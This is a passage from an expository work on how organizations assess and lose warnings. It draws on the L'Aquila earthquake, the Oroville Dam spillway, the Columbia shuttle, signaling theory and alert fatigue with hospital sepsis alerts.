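A manager who counts only the company's own losses will get different answers. If the company's share of the $5 million were $500,000, closing would cost it twice as much as a fire, so it would have no reason to close even a site it knew to be dangerous, or to pay for a check.

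### What makes a check worth running

At 11%, the company should be willing to pay up to about $457,000 for a perfect check, because the check has an 11% chance of saving the $4 million difference between a fire and a closure. Real checks make mistakes, and some are worth nothing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains, in discussing a tuberculosis test, that a further test is useful only if it can move the probability across a treatment threshold.

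Suppose the manager sends a colleague to look at the panels from the pavement, and that this colleague worries about half of all hazardous sites and 40% of sound ones. If he is worried, the chance of hazard rises from 11% to 14%. If he is not, it falls to 10%. Both are under 20%, so the site stays open either way, and the visit only adds a record that someone inspected the panels. A laboratory test that catches 80% of hazardous panels and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones could change the decision, because a bad result would raise the chance of hazard to 67%. A good result would lower it to below 3%.

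People may also undervalue a check by thinking of it as pass or fail. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, notes that many medical tests give a reading on a scale, and that the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A doctor who ignores this will test too seldom. Similarly, a manager already worried about the panels might reasonably act on a reading that was technically a pass.

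### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the certificate and the warning are independent once we know whether the site is hazardous, and often they aren't. Hazardous sites that pass certification must be as likely to prompt a letter as hazardous sites that fail it, and the same must be true of sound sites.

Suppose 70% of hazards are visible on the surface, and the certifier catches all of those but none of the hidden ones. If tenants also notice only visible hazards, their true warnings all come from sites that have already failed certification. A tenant at a certified site is then no more likely to write if the panels are dangerous than if they are sound, so her letter provides no evidence of a hazard, and the chance of one stays at 0.64%. But if tenants notice every hidden hazard, perhaps because they have seen behind the panels and the certifier inspected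 only the outside, a letter from a certified site is 33 times as likely if the panels are dangerous as if they are sound, and the chance of a hazard rises to 18%. Tenants' overall hit rate could be 60% in both cases, so the manager needs to ask what this sender could see that the assessor could not.

The overlap is worst when the sender and the assessor used the same data. If a researcher or an AI model reads the certifier's test report and concludes that the panels are dangerous, the warning adds a new interpretation but no new observations. The sender may well be right, as an outsider who objected to the safety factor of 1.09 at Brumadinho would have been. But the manager can't settle the disagreement by multiplying ratios, and should have somebody competent reread the report.

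How much a repeated warning adds also depends on whether it is independent of the first. A second letter from a tenant who had noticed the problem independently would raise the chance from 11% to 72%. Ten letters from tenants who had all watched the same video would be little more evidence than one letter. The same is true of ten runs of one AI model on the same photographs.

### The radon warnings at L'Aquila

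Officials can be right to reject a warning even when the disaster then happens, and such cases are the hardest for anyone who wants organizations to take warnings more seriously.

From late 2008, small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy that earlier earthquakes had largely destroyed in 1461 and 1703. Prosecutors later counted 69 tremors in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who lived there, had set up four home-made detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that escapes from rock. He believed that radon levels changed in the day before an earthquake, and he began to make predictions, according to Hall (2011), in *At Fault?*. In late March he told the mayor of Sulmona, a town about 30 miles away, that an earthquake would strike in six to 24 hours. Some residents left. Nothing happened, and they had returned home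 by the time of the real earthquake, as a seismologist recounts in Los Angeles Times' *Did scientist foresee the Italy quake?*

Giuliani said that on 30 March civil-protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and barred him from making public statements. That afternoon a magnitude 4.1 shock hit L'Aquila. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Department of Civil Protection, summoned the government's commission on major risks to meet in the city the next day. *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013) quotes a wiretap in which Bertolaso told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation" intended to reassure people.

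The scientists at the meeting were fairly careful. Enzo Boschi, a geophysicist, called a repeat of the 1703 earthquake unlikely in the short term but would not rule it out. But Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, had told television reporters before the meeting that there was "no danger". He agreed when a journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine. He also said that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy. This was wrong, and two of the scientists later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with it.

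Shortly before 11 pm on 5 April another strong tremor shook the city. When Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, was a child, his father took the family outside for the night whenever the ground moved. Vittorini discussed with his wife and nine-year-old daughter whether to go out. He persuaded them to stay in because he remembered the statements that each shock made a large one less likely. At 3:32 am a magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their building. His wife and daughter were among the 309 people it killed.

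The Italian government then asked ten earthquake scientists from nine countries to report on forecasting. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) found that at least two of Giuliani's predictions had been false alarms, and found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. If the mayor of Sulmona had evacuated the town, he would have done so a week before the earthquake and in the wrong place. Other research on radon, animal behaviour, groundwater and electromagnetic signals had not produced a method that worked either, and nobody had shown that Giuliani's likelihood ratio was above 1.

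### Rejecting a warning is not evidence of safety

A warning with no predictive value doesn't change the probability of the event. In L'Aquila, that probability was already higher than in an ordinary week. The official hazard map put the city in one of the most dangerous zones in Italy, and a decade earlier one of the scientists on the risk commission had compiled a survey that listed more than 550 masonry buildings there at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Jordan, who had chaired the international commission, estimates that a swarm of tremors then under way had raised the chance of a large earthquake perhaps 100-fold. The chance was still small, and by his estimate an alarm would have been more than a hundred times as likely to be wrong as silence.

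Officials therefore had good grounds for telling people that Giuliani's method did not work, but none for telling them that there was no danger, which needed separate evidence. The commission calls a flat statement that no earthquake will occur an "anti-alarm", and many people in L'Aquila took the official statements as one. Jordan argues that Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. They could not know the answer, but they could have told people that the risk had gone up and how to prepare.

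California's officials had dealt with a similar swarm that same month, when a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault on 24 March 2009. Within hours the state's panel of earthquake advisers held a conference call and put the chance of a major earthquake at 1% to 5% over the next several days, falling quickly after that. Jordan and Jones (2010), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, explain that the panel was following a scale agreed years before, with four alert levels running from 0.1% to above 25%. The system was far from perfect, and the state did not issue a formal advisory, although it had done so for a weaker shock in 2001. But the scale let the panel say that a major earthquake was more likely than usual but still unlikely, which nobody in L'Aquila managed to say in public.

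Even an accurate probability for the L'Aquila earthquake might not have justified a general evacuation. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) compared costs and benefits for L'Aquila and concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that any measures should focus on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) put the ordinary daily chance of such an earthquake there at 0.002%. Counting the extra tremors raised this to about 0.01%. A model that also used the growing share of larger tremors reached 0.45% just before the earthquake. That would have justified moving people out of the most fragile houses three days ahead, if evacuation cost $50 per person per day and a life was worth $1 million. However,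 Gulia and colleagues built this model with hindsight, and they say it needs testing on many other swarms, including ones that no large earthquake followed.

A family deciding whether to sleep in the car has much less to lose by acting on a warning than a city does. If a night in the car costs $20 per person, the lowest evacuation cost that Gulia and colleagues considered, leaving is justified under the rule when the chance of dying indoors exceeds 1 in 50,000. With a 0.01% chance of the earthquake, the building would have to be so weak that the earthquake would kill one in five occupants, while one in 225 is enough if the chance is 0.45%. Staying indoors might therefore have been a defensible choice for many families even with honest information, but Vittorini was relying on a claim that the tremors made him safer.

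The commission recommended that the authorities publish earthquake probabilities regularly, in both quiet periods and crises, and that they weigh costs and benefits to decide in advance the probabilities at which they will act. Jordan adds that scientists should supply the probabilities and leave officials to decide how to respond.

In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. The prosecutor agreed, but said the charge concerned a failure to assess and explain the risk. Appeal judges cleared the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. They found a proven link between an expert's statements and some victims' actions only in his case, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Italy's highest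 court upheld both outcomes a year later, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

The original convictions had already changed how officials behaved. BBC News' *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* describes an evacuation in the Garfagnana area the year after the trial. People slept in cars and schools, and staff emptied hospitals and care homes, but no earthquake came. The new head of civil protection called this alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". An official who fears prison for missing a hazard, but faces little penalty for a false alarm, will act at a much lower probability than the harms and benefits to the public would justify.

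### Senders who pay nothing for being wrong

De Bernardinis gave up nothing when he offered his reassurance. An LSE article (2012) relates an argument that officials in countries such as Italy have sometimes played down risks because they would face few consequences for being wrong. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without giving anything up, and most unsolicited warnings are also cheap talk.

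Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed how much such talk can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows how bad something is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a recipient, who knows only that every value is equally likely, decides how strongly to respond. The recipient wants the response to match the true value, but the sender wants it slightly higher, say by 0.05, much as a tenant wants a little more fire safety than the company paying for it. If the recipient believed exact figures, a sender who knew the danger was 0.50 would report 0.55. The recipient would expect this and adjust the figure down, so the sender would raise it again, and exact figures would soon convey no information.

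The sender can still credibly report a rough category of risk, because a sender near the middle of one category has nothing to gain by claiming the next. With a gap of 0.05, there can be at most three categories: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. The top category covers everything from moderately bad to catastrophic. When the gap reaches 0.25, no statement conveys any information. The recipient should then ignore the sender's words even if they happen to be true, and the sender gains nothing by writing.

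It is more reasonable to discount the adjectives in a warning than the person who sent it. When a tenant writes that something is "extremely dangerous", the company can infer little more than that the problem is not trivial, and even less if she also wants a rent reduction.

A sender can make a claim more convincing by doing something that would not be worth doing if the claim were false. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) is the classic account. In its model, some workers produce 1 unit for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches them nothing useful, but the less productive workers need twice as much effort to complete the same amount. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling then raises a worker's pay by 1. The effort it takes is equivalent to 0.75 in pay for a productive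 worker and 1.5 for a less productive one, so only the productive workers get the schooling. The employer can therefore trust the diploma as a sign of productivity.

The same condition applies to warnings. A flat $100 fee for sending one would deter careful and careless tenants alike, and poor tenants most of all. A $100 deposit would work better if the company returned it whenever a check found the hazard. A tenant who is 90% sure would then expect to lose $10, and one who is 5% sure would expect to lose $95. If the deposit stopped nine in ten of the false warnings in the panel example and one in six of the true ones, the hit rate would fall to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0.3%. A letter would then raise the chance of hazard at a certified site to 52% instead of 11%. Losing a sixth of the true warnings may still be unacceptable where lives are at stake. Few landlords could decently ask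 for a deposit, but a sender who gives her name and stakes her professional reputation on a claim takes a similar risk.

A sender's willingness to take such risks shows how confident they are, but not whether that confidence is justified. Giuliani kept making predictions at some risk to himself and seems to have believed them, but this did not make his detectors more accurate.

A detailed technical letter also used to be a rough sign that the writer had thought carefully about the hazard, since few people would otherwise spend a weekend writing one. People can now produce such letters with almost no effort by using language models.

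A sender with no reputation or money to stake can still propose a test that would settle the question. If the tenant writes that the panel beside the north stairwell has no label on the back, and that a strip cut from it will burn, the manager can check both claims without judging her character. But the company still has to pay for the test, and if requests are free to make, even an honest sender can use up its budget by asking for a thousand of them.

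## How a warning is lost inside an organization

A tenant can propose a cheap test that would settle the matter and still never get it, because the person who opens her letter can rarely order one. Someone has to receive the letter, classify it, pass it on, compare it with the file, answer it and close the case. Each step can go wrong even when everyone involved acts sensibly.

| Step | What can go wrong | Why it looks sensible |
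|---|---|---|
| Received | The letter never enters the official record | Staff cannot consider everything that people send |
| Classified | Someone treats a hazard as an inquiry or a maintenance item | Most letters like it were one or the other |
| Assigned | It goes to the people who built or approved the thing | They know the most about it |
| Compared with the file | Someone checks it against a summary instead of the original measurements | The summary is official, short and to hand |
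| Answered | The reply deals with a question the sender did not ask | The reply is accurate, and it is due today |
| Closed | The next reviewer cites the reply as a finding | Reopening the question implies that a colleague was wrong |

Losses at successive steps compound. If a true warning has a 90% chance of getting through each of six independent steps, it has a 53% chance of getting through them all. At 80% a step, the chance is 26%. These losses would matter less if the steps removed false warnings much more often than true ones, but a clerk who sends letters to the wrong office misdirects true and false warnings alike. The residents of Wang Fuk Court met this problem when departments passed their complaints around.

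### The warning about Oroville's hillside

Oroville Dam in northern California is 770 feet high, the tallest in the United States. The state's Department of Water Resources owns it, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses it. When the lake is too full, operators open gates at the top of the service spillway, a long concrete chute that carries water down to the Feather River. If the lake keeps rising, water runs over the emergency spillway, a concrete lip about 1,700 feet wide at the top of a bare hillside. The designers estimated the chance of this overflow at about 1 in 450 in any year. They expected the water to erode the hillside but thought the lip would hold.

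On 17 October 2005, while FERC was considering a new 50-year licence, three environmental groups (the Sierra Club, the South Yuba River Citizens League and Friends of the River) asked it to make the department armour the hillside. Armouring usually means covering the ground with concrete or boulders. The groups quoted a 2002 memorandum in which the Yuba County Water Agency predicted severe erosion over 50 to 70 acres and debris that might block the river. They also argued that losing the lip could "threaten lives in the protected floodplain downstream" (Jacobs and Northey, 2017, *Regulators rebuffed 2005 warning about Calif. dam’s spillway*).

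The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated what later went wrong at the dam, traced the filing through the department's emails. FERC asked the department for a response on 29 November, six weeks after the filing and two days after the Sacramento Bee had reported on it. The department replied the same day in 17 emails, describing them in the first as the result of "about 2 hours of research by me and my staff". In an accompanying memo, the department's geology section concluded that the emergency spillway stood on "bedrock that will not erode".

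The geologists attached nine borehole logs, which record the rock a drill brings up at each depth. All nine came from along the lip, where builders had dug down to good rock, and none from the hillside below it. Even so, six described weathered or soft rock to depths of 22 to 44 feet. Nobody at the department or FERC noticed that the logs contradicted the memo.

Drilling logs for the hillside did exist. Geologists had drilled there in the early 1960s for a chute that the department then built elsewhere, and in 1962 they reported deep, irregular weathering and advised protecting the rock wherever erosion would be critical. The department could therefore have settled the question by finding a 43-year-old report, without new drilling. In 2005, geologists told FERC that they could not find some of the logs and were sending a summary sheet instead. They seem to have thought the summary was enough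 because they believed they already knew the rock was sound. They later told the Independent Forensic Team that older colleagues had always described it that way, and one of the emails to FERC said that everyone had discussed "this exact issue" at a safety review the year before and dismissed it.

The State Water Contractors, 29 public agencies that pay for the state's water system, replied to FERC in May 2006 together with the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California. They objected that the Yuba memorandum was not in the record, and said FERC should either obtain it or treat its contents as "anecdotal and without technical merit". They also complained that Sutter County and Yuba City, which are downstream and had raised similar concerns, had offered no evidence of a problem with the hillside. The engineer who reviewed the groups' filing for this reply later explained that he had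 assumed the designers used proper safety factors and geologists had inspected the foundations competently, although both points were in dispute. The contractors also had a financial interest, and according to Governing they refused to pay the estimated $100 million cost of armouring the hillside.

FERC's staff gave a better answer in July 2006, when John Onderdonk, a senior civil engineer, wrote that the emergency spillway met FERC's guidelines, which accept "significant damage" to such a structure in a rare flood. He thought the spillway could take 350,000 cubic feet of water per second without endangering the dam or control of the lake. His answer allowed for a good deal of erosion but assumed that the spillway's lip would survive. Ron Stork of Friends of the River told Jacobs and Northey that it also missed the point that a dam just upstream of a populated area should not rely on an unlined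 spillway for flood control.

FERC never formally ruled on the request, because by 2017 it had still not issued the licence. The department, though, considered the matter settled, and its 2005 memo, which had taken an afternoon, became a source for later work. In June 2008 state officials wrote in an environmental report that no government or independent review had raised "significant concerns" about the hillside's stability, according to KTVU's *California dam managers dismissed flood concern 12 years ago*. In 2009 department engineers had about 200 hours, including 20 for geologists, to estimate how much of the hillside would wash away. They started from the 2005 memo and allowed for about four feet of erodible material, although a table in their own report listed soil and weathered rock to a depth of 36.5 feet. Five years later a safety review accepted that the rock below the lip would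 resist erosion.

### The evacuation of February 2017

On 7 February 2017 the concrete chute broke. Water got through cracks and joints and lifted a slab, and the flow then eroded the weak rock underneath. Operators closed the gates to inspect the damage. They had to choose between sending more water down the broken chute and letting the lake rise over the lip.

The department's own geologists and dam engineers went back to the old records that week, saw how poor the rock was and argued strongly for using the chute. Operations staff were more worried that debris and high water in the river would flood the power plant, and managers sided with them. On the evening of 10 February, managers cut the flow down the chute from 65,000 to 55,000 cubic feet per second. The water level at the power plant was already falling, but several of those involved learned this only when the Independent Forensic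 Team told them.

The lake then overflowed the lip for the first time in the dam's history, peaking at about 12,000 cubic feet per second, less than 4% of what Onderdonk had thought the spillway could handle. Erosion spread quickly towards the lip, and on 12 February the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave. The lip held, and there was no flood.

The three groups were right that the hillside would erode severely and that this could endanger people downstream. They did not predict that the concrete chute would fail, or that managers would hold back water from it while it was still usable. The groups had been thinking of large floods, but the lake overflowed in a much smaller one. Armouring the hillside would not have saved the chute, although it would probably have made the evacuation unnecessary. It is unclear whether more erosion would have released the lake, the worst outcome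 the groups had warned of.

A reasonable official could have declined to spend the $100 million on armouring. By the designers' figures, the lake had about a 10% chance of going over the lip during a 50-year licence, so armouring was worth the money only if an overflow without it would cost more than about $950 million. The true odds were higher, because anything that disabled the chute would also send water over the lip, and nobody had included this in the estimate. Failing to read the borehole logs is much harder to defend, because reading them would have cost a few days' pay.

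### Why inspectors missed the fault

State and federal inspectors had visited Oroville for almost half a century, and independent consultants had reviewed it about every five years. The Independent Forensic Team concluded that more frequent inspections would probably not have helped, because the inspectors had already seen the warning signs. The chute cracked along its drainpipes almost as soon as builders finished it. In 1969 engineers found the amount of water from the drains "mystifying". After that, inspectors recorded the cracks and flows as normal year after year.

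Inspectors often looked at the chute only from the deck at the top, where they could not see the steep section that later failed. The five-year reviews concentrated on what had changed since the last one, which is a poor way to find a fault that dates from construction, and reviewers copied some passages from earlier reviews. The 2014 review was more thorough, and KQED notes that it considered serious failures at both spillways. But the reviewers ruled these out, largely because they did not think either would release the lake. Apparently nobody had ever reviewed the chute's design, construction records and repair history together.

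The investigators found that most of these habits were typical of large dam owners and declined to blame any one person or organization. A panel that re-examined the federal regulator's role recommended changes to the five-year reviews and to the sessions in which engineers list ways a dam could fail (FERC, 2018).

### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

At Oroville the warning came from outsiders with an old memorandum, but the alarm about the space shuttle Columbia came from NASA's own engineers and contractors, who were looking at film of the previous day's launch.

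About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam roughly two feet long broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2011). The wing's front edge was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, which protected it from the heat of re-entry. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which military telescopes or satellites might be able to take.

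The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three requests. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch photographs, made the first request to shuttle manager Wayne Hale on 17 January. Four days later, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, made the second to Lambert Austin, NASA's head of shuttle integration, on behalf of employees analyzing the strike. Those analysts, known as the Debris Assessment Team, agreed the same day that their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, should also make a request. Rocha emailed managers in his own engineering directorate, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

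Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which started to prepare. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, found out and began asking colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They all said no, and she had the request cancelled about 90 minutes after Hale made it. Rocha's email had gone through the engineering directorate rather than the mission's chain of command, so managers regarded the pictures as something engineers would like rather than something the flight needed.

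Managers declined because turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt experiments, earlier pictures had not been very sharp, and Ham thought nothing could be done about any damage. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures would be, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no sign that anyone had asked what they would cost. The board's later analysis suggested that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

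The engineers used a formula called Crater to estimate how deeply debris would cut into the heat-resistant tiles under the wing. It predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers themselves discounted this part of the warning because Crater had overestimated damage in tests. Those tests had used pieces of about three cubic inches, and the board estimated that the piece that hit the wing was 400 times larger.

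The board concluded that managers had reversed the burden of proof. NASA normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe. This time, managers wanted the Debris Assessment Team to show that the flight was unsafe before they would request pictures, but the team needed the pictures to do so. At Oroville, the water contractors similarly faulted two local governments for offering no evidence about a hillside, though its borehole logs were in the state's files. A recipient can reasonably demand strong evidence before closing a building or abandoning a mission, but not before running a simple check.

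### Three theories of why this happens

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied official accident inquiries for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which facts that contradict the accepted view of a hazard accumulate and nobody puts them together. He also found that organizations tend to dismiss complaints from outsiders because staff assume they know better than the people complaining. His theory therefore predicts that an organization will usually already have the decisive information, and that it will give less weight to the same fact when an outsider reports it.

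The first prediction fits Oroville's hillside almost perfectly, but the second fits less well. In February 2017 the department's own engineers made much the same case as the environmental groups had, with better evidence, and managers still overruled them. NASA's engineers were insiders too. Outsiders' warnings are probably easier to dismiss, but warnings from colleagues who have no say in the decision may be dismissed almost as easily.

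The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals in one of its boosters failed. Engineers had found seals eroded by hot gas after earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. Each time, they analyzed the damage, decided there was enough margin, and recorded the damage as acceptable. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, people followed NASA's procedures at every stage and still reached a bad decision.

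Only Vaughan's theory predicts that an anomaly will worry people less each time they survive it. The foam fits this prediction. NASA's designers had required that the tank shed no debris, but debris hit the shuttle on every flight, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. The cracks in Oroville's chute also fit. The hillside does not, because no water had ever gone over the lip, so there was no deviation to get used to.

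Surviving an anomaly is some evidence that it is harmless, but how much depends on which cases people count. Shuttle managers pointed to 112 flights without serious foam damage. Even if foam had a 2.6% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, a record that good would have a one-in-twenty chance of occurring. But only six of those flights had lost large pieces from the part of the tank where Columbia's foam came off, and nobody had noticed two of the six at the time. Even if each of these incidents had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all six flights landed safely. The record was therefore weak evidence that the kind of strike Columbia suffered was harmless.

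The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain an exercise of power. In his view, managers under pressure to launch Challenger overruled engineers who had told them not to. Some of the Columbia evidence supports him. On 21 January Ham reread NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam and told her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Evidently she had not come to believe the reasoning was sound. The board thought she was by then more concerned about the next launch, which NASA would have to delay if the reasoning did not hold up. Headquarters had set 19 February 2004 as the launch date for a section of the space station and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

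Vaughan replies that pressure from above affects decisions largely by changing what engineers and managers consider normal. Her book had already traced Challenger's schedule to bargains between NASA, Congress and the White House. She later helped write the chapter in which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents and examined the political and budgetary decisions behind them. This answers the charge that she ignored power, but it makes her theory harder to test, because a manager who no longer sees a problem and one who sees it but feels unable to stop can now both count as support. Private messages such as Ham's are about the only way to tell the two apart.

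In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that audits spread partly because they reassure people, and that auditors increasingly examine an organization's systems for controlling risk instead of the risk itself. When an audit fails, people usually respond by demanding more audits. Unlike Turner and Vaughan, he therefore predicts that an organization can add inspections for years without learning any more about the hazard.

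Oroville's five-year reviews, with their copied passages, look much like this. But the 2014 review was a real attempt to work out how the dam might fail, and it went wrong mainly because the reviewers believed what the department told them about the rock. Gujarat's factory audits also count against the strongest reading of Power's argument, since auditors reported far more truthfully once researchers changed their incentives.

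## How many false alarms wear down the response

A warning that gets through every step inside an organization may still reach someone who has read dozens like it that came to nothing. People respond less to alerts when they receive many that are false or irrelevant, an effect called alert fatigue. Hospitals have the best records of it. When a doctor prescribes a drug that might react badly with another, the hospital's software shows an alert and logs what the doctor does next. A doctor who dismisses the alert and prescribes the drug anyway has overridden it.

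Hospitals install these alerts themselves, so they are not unsolicited, and doctors receive far more of them than landlords receive letters about fire safety. We therefore can't use doctors' override rates to estimate how often landlords ignore tenants. But the hospital logs include the alerts that led to nothing, which disaster inquiries miss, so researchers can use the logs to work out what makes people stop responding.

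### Volume, repetition, irrelevance and distrust

People may stop responding because they get more alerts than they have time to read, or because the same alert keeps coming back. An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to what the person is doing. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and not being interested just then in a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. People may also learn that a source is unreliable and stop relying on it, however few alerts it sends. One interviewee reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not depend on them.

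The remedy depends on the cause. Showing an alert once instead of five times reduces repetition, but it won't restore the trust of a doctor who has decided that the alerts are worthless.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these causes using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York City. A clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as flu vaccines, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

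Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient that year. But clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders as often as those who saw fewer, and acceptance of six newly launched reminders did not decline over the following months. The number of reminders and their repetition therefore seem to matter more than how busy clinicians are or how new the reminders are.

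This evidence is moderate because the researchers compared clinicians with one another, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Earlier work is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They did not find that kind of decline in their own study.

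### Responding as often as the alarm is right

People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it has proved true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) traces the finding to an experiment that James Bliss published in 1995. Students worked at a demanding computer task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine, depending on the group. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, and the rest responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

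Matching is usually worse than a consistent rule. In the earlier example of the wall panels, tenants wrote from 34 certified sites, of which four were hazardous. A manager who matches will investigate about four of the 34 letters. If she picks them at random, there is a 59% chance that she finds none of the four hazards. Checking all 34 would be well worth the cost, as calculated earlier. If checks were too expensive to be worthwhile, she would do best to check none. Checking some of the letters makes sense only if she can tell which letters are more likely to be right, or can't afford to check them all.

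### When an override is correct

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies in which experts judged whether doctors had been right to dismiss alerts.

| What the alert was about | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that experts judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
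| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Risks to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

With ranges this wide, you can tell almost nothing about harm from an override rate alone. If doctors at a hospital dismiss 90% of alerts, the doctors may be careless or the alerts may be bad, and the only way to find out is to review the dismissed alerts.

One such review, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, covers primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors still overrode about 60% of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers sampled overrides only from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of the sample appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The figure for all clinicians could be quite different, but if the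 sample were typical, doctors would have wrongly dismissed about one alert in five.

Doctors sometimes override an alert they agree with. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. In about 60% of the overrides, the doctors said they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* makes a similar point about doctors who dismiss an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing. The software counts an override in these cases even though the alert worked.

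Forcing people to pay attention doesn't always change their minds either. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password to override an alert, and hear why the drugs should not be combined. Doctors still overrode 65% of the alerts. Inattention cannot explain that figure, although the doctors may have been wrong to override them.

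### Better predictions and the sepsis alerts

If false alarms cause the trouble, more accurate software should help, and the recent history of sepsis alerts shows how much. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delayed treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

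*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that an independent test in 2021 found that the model identified only 33% of patients with sepsis, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this figure ranged from 47% to 83% in other tests.

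Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new version gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, roughly twice the old version's 7% to 14%.

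That is a real improvement, but most of the flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. A nurse who responded only as often as the alerts were correct would act on 3% to 5% of them. In a simulation, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

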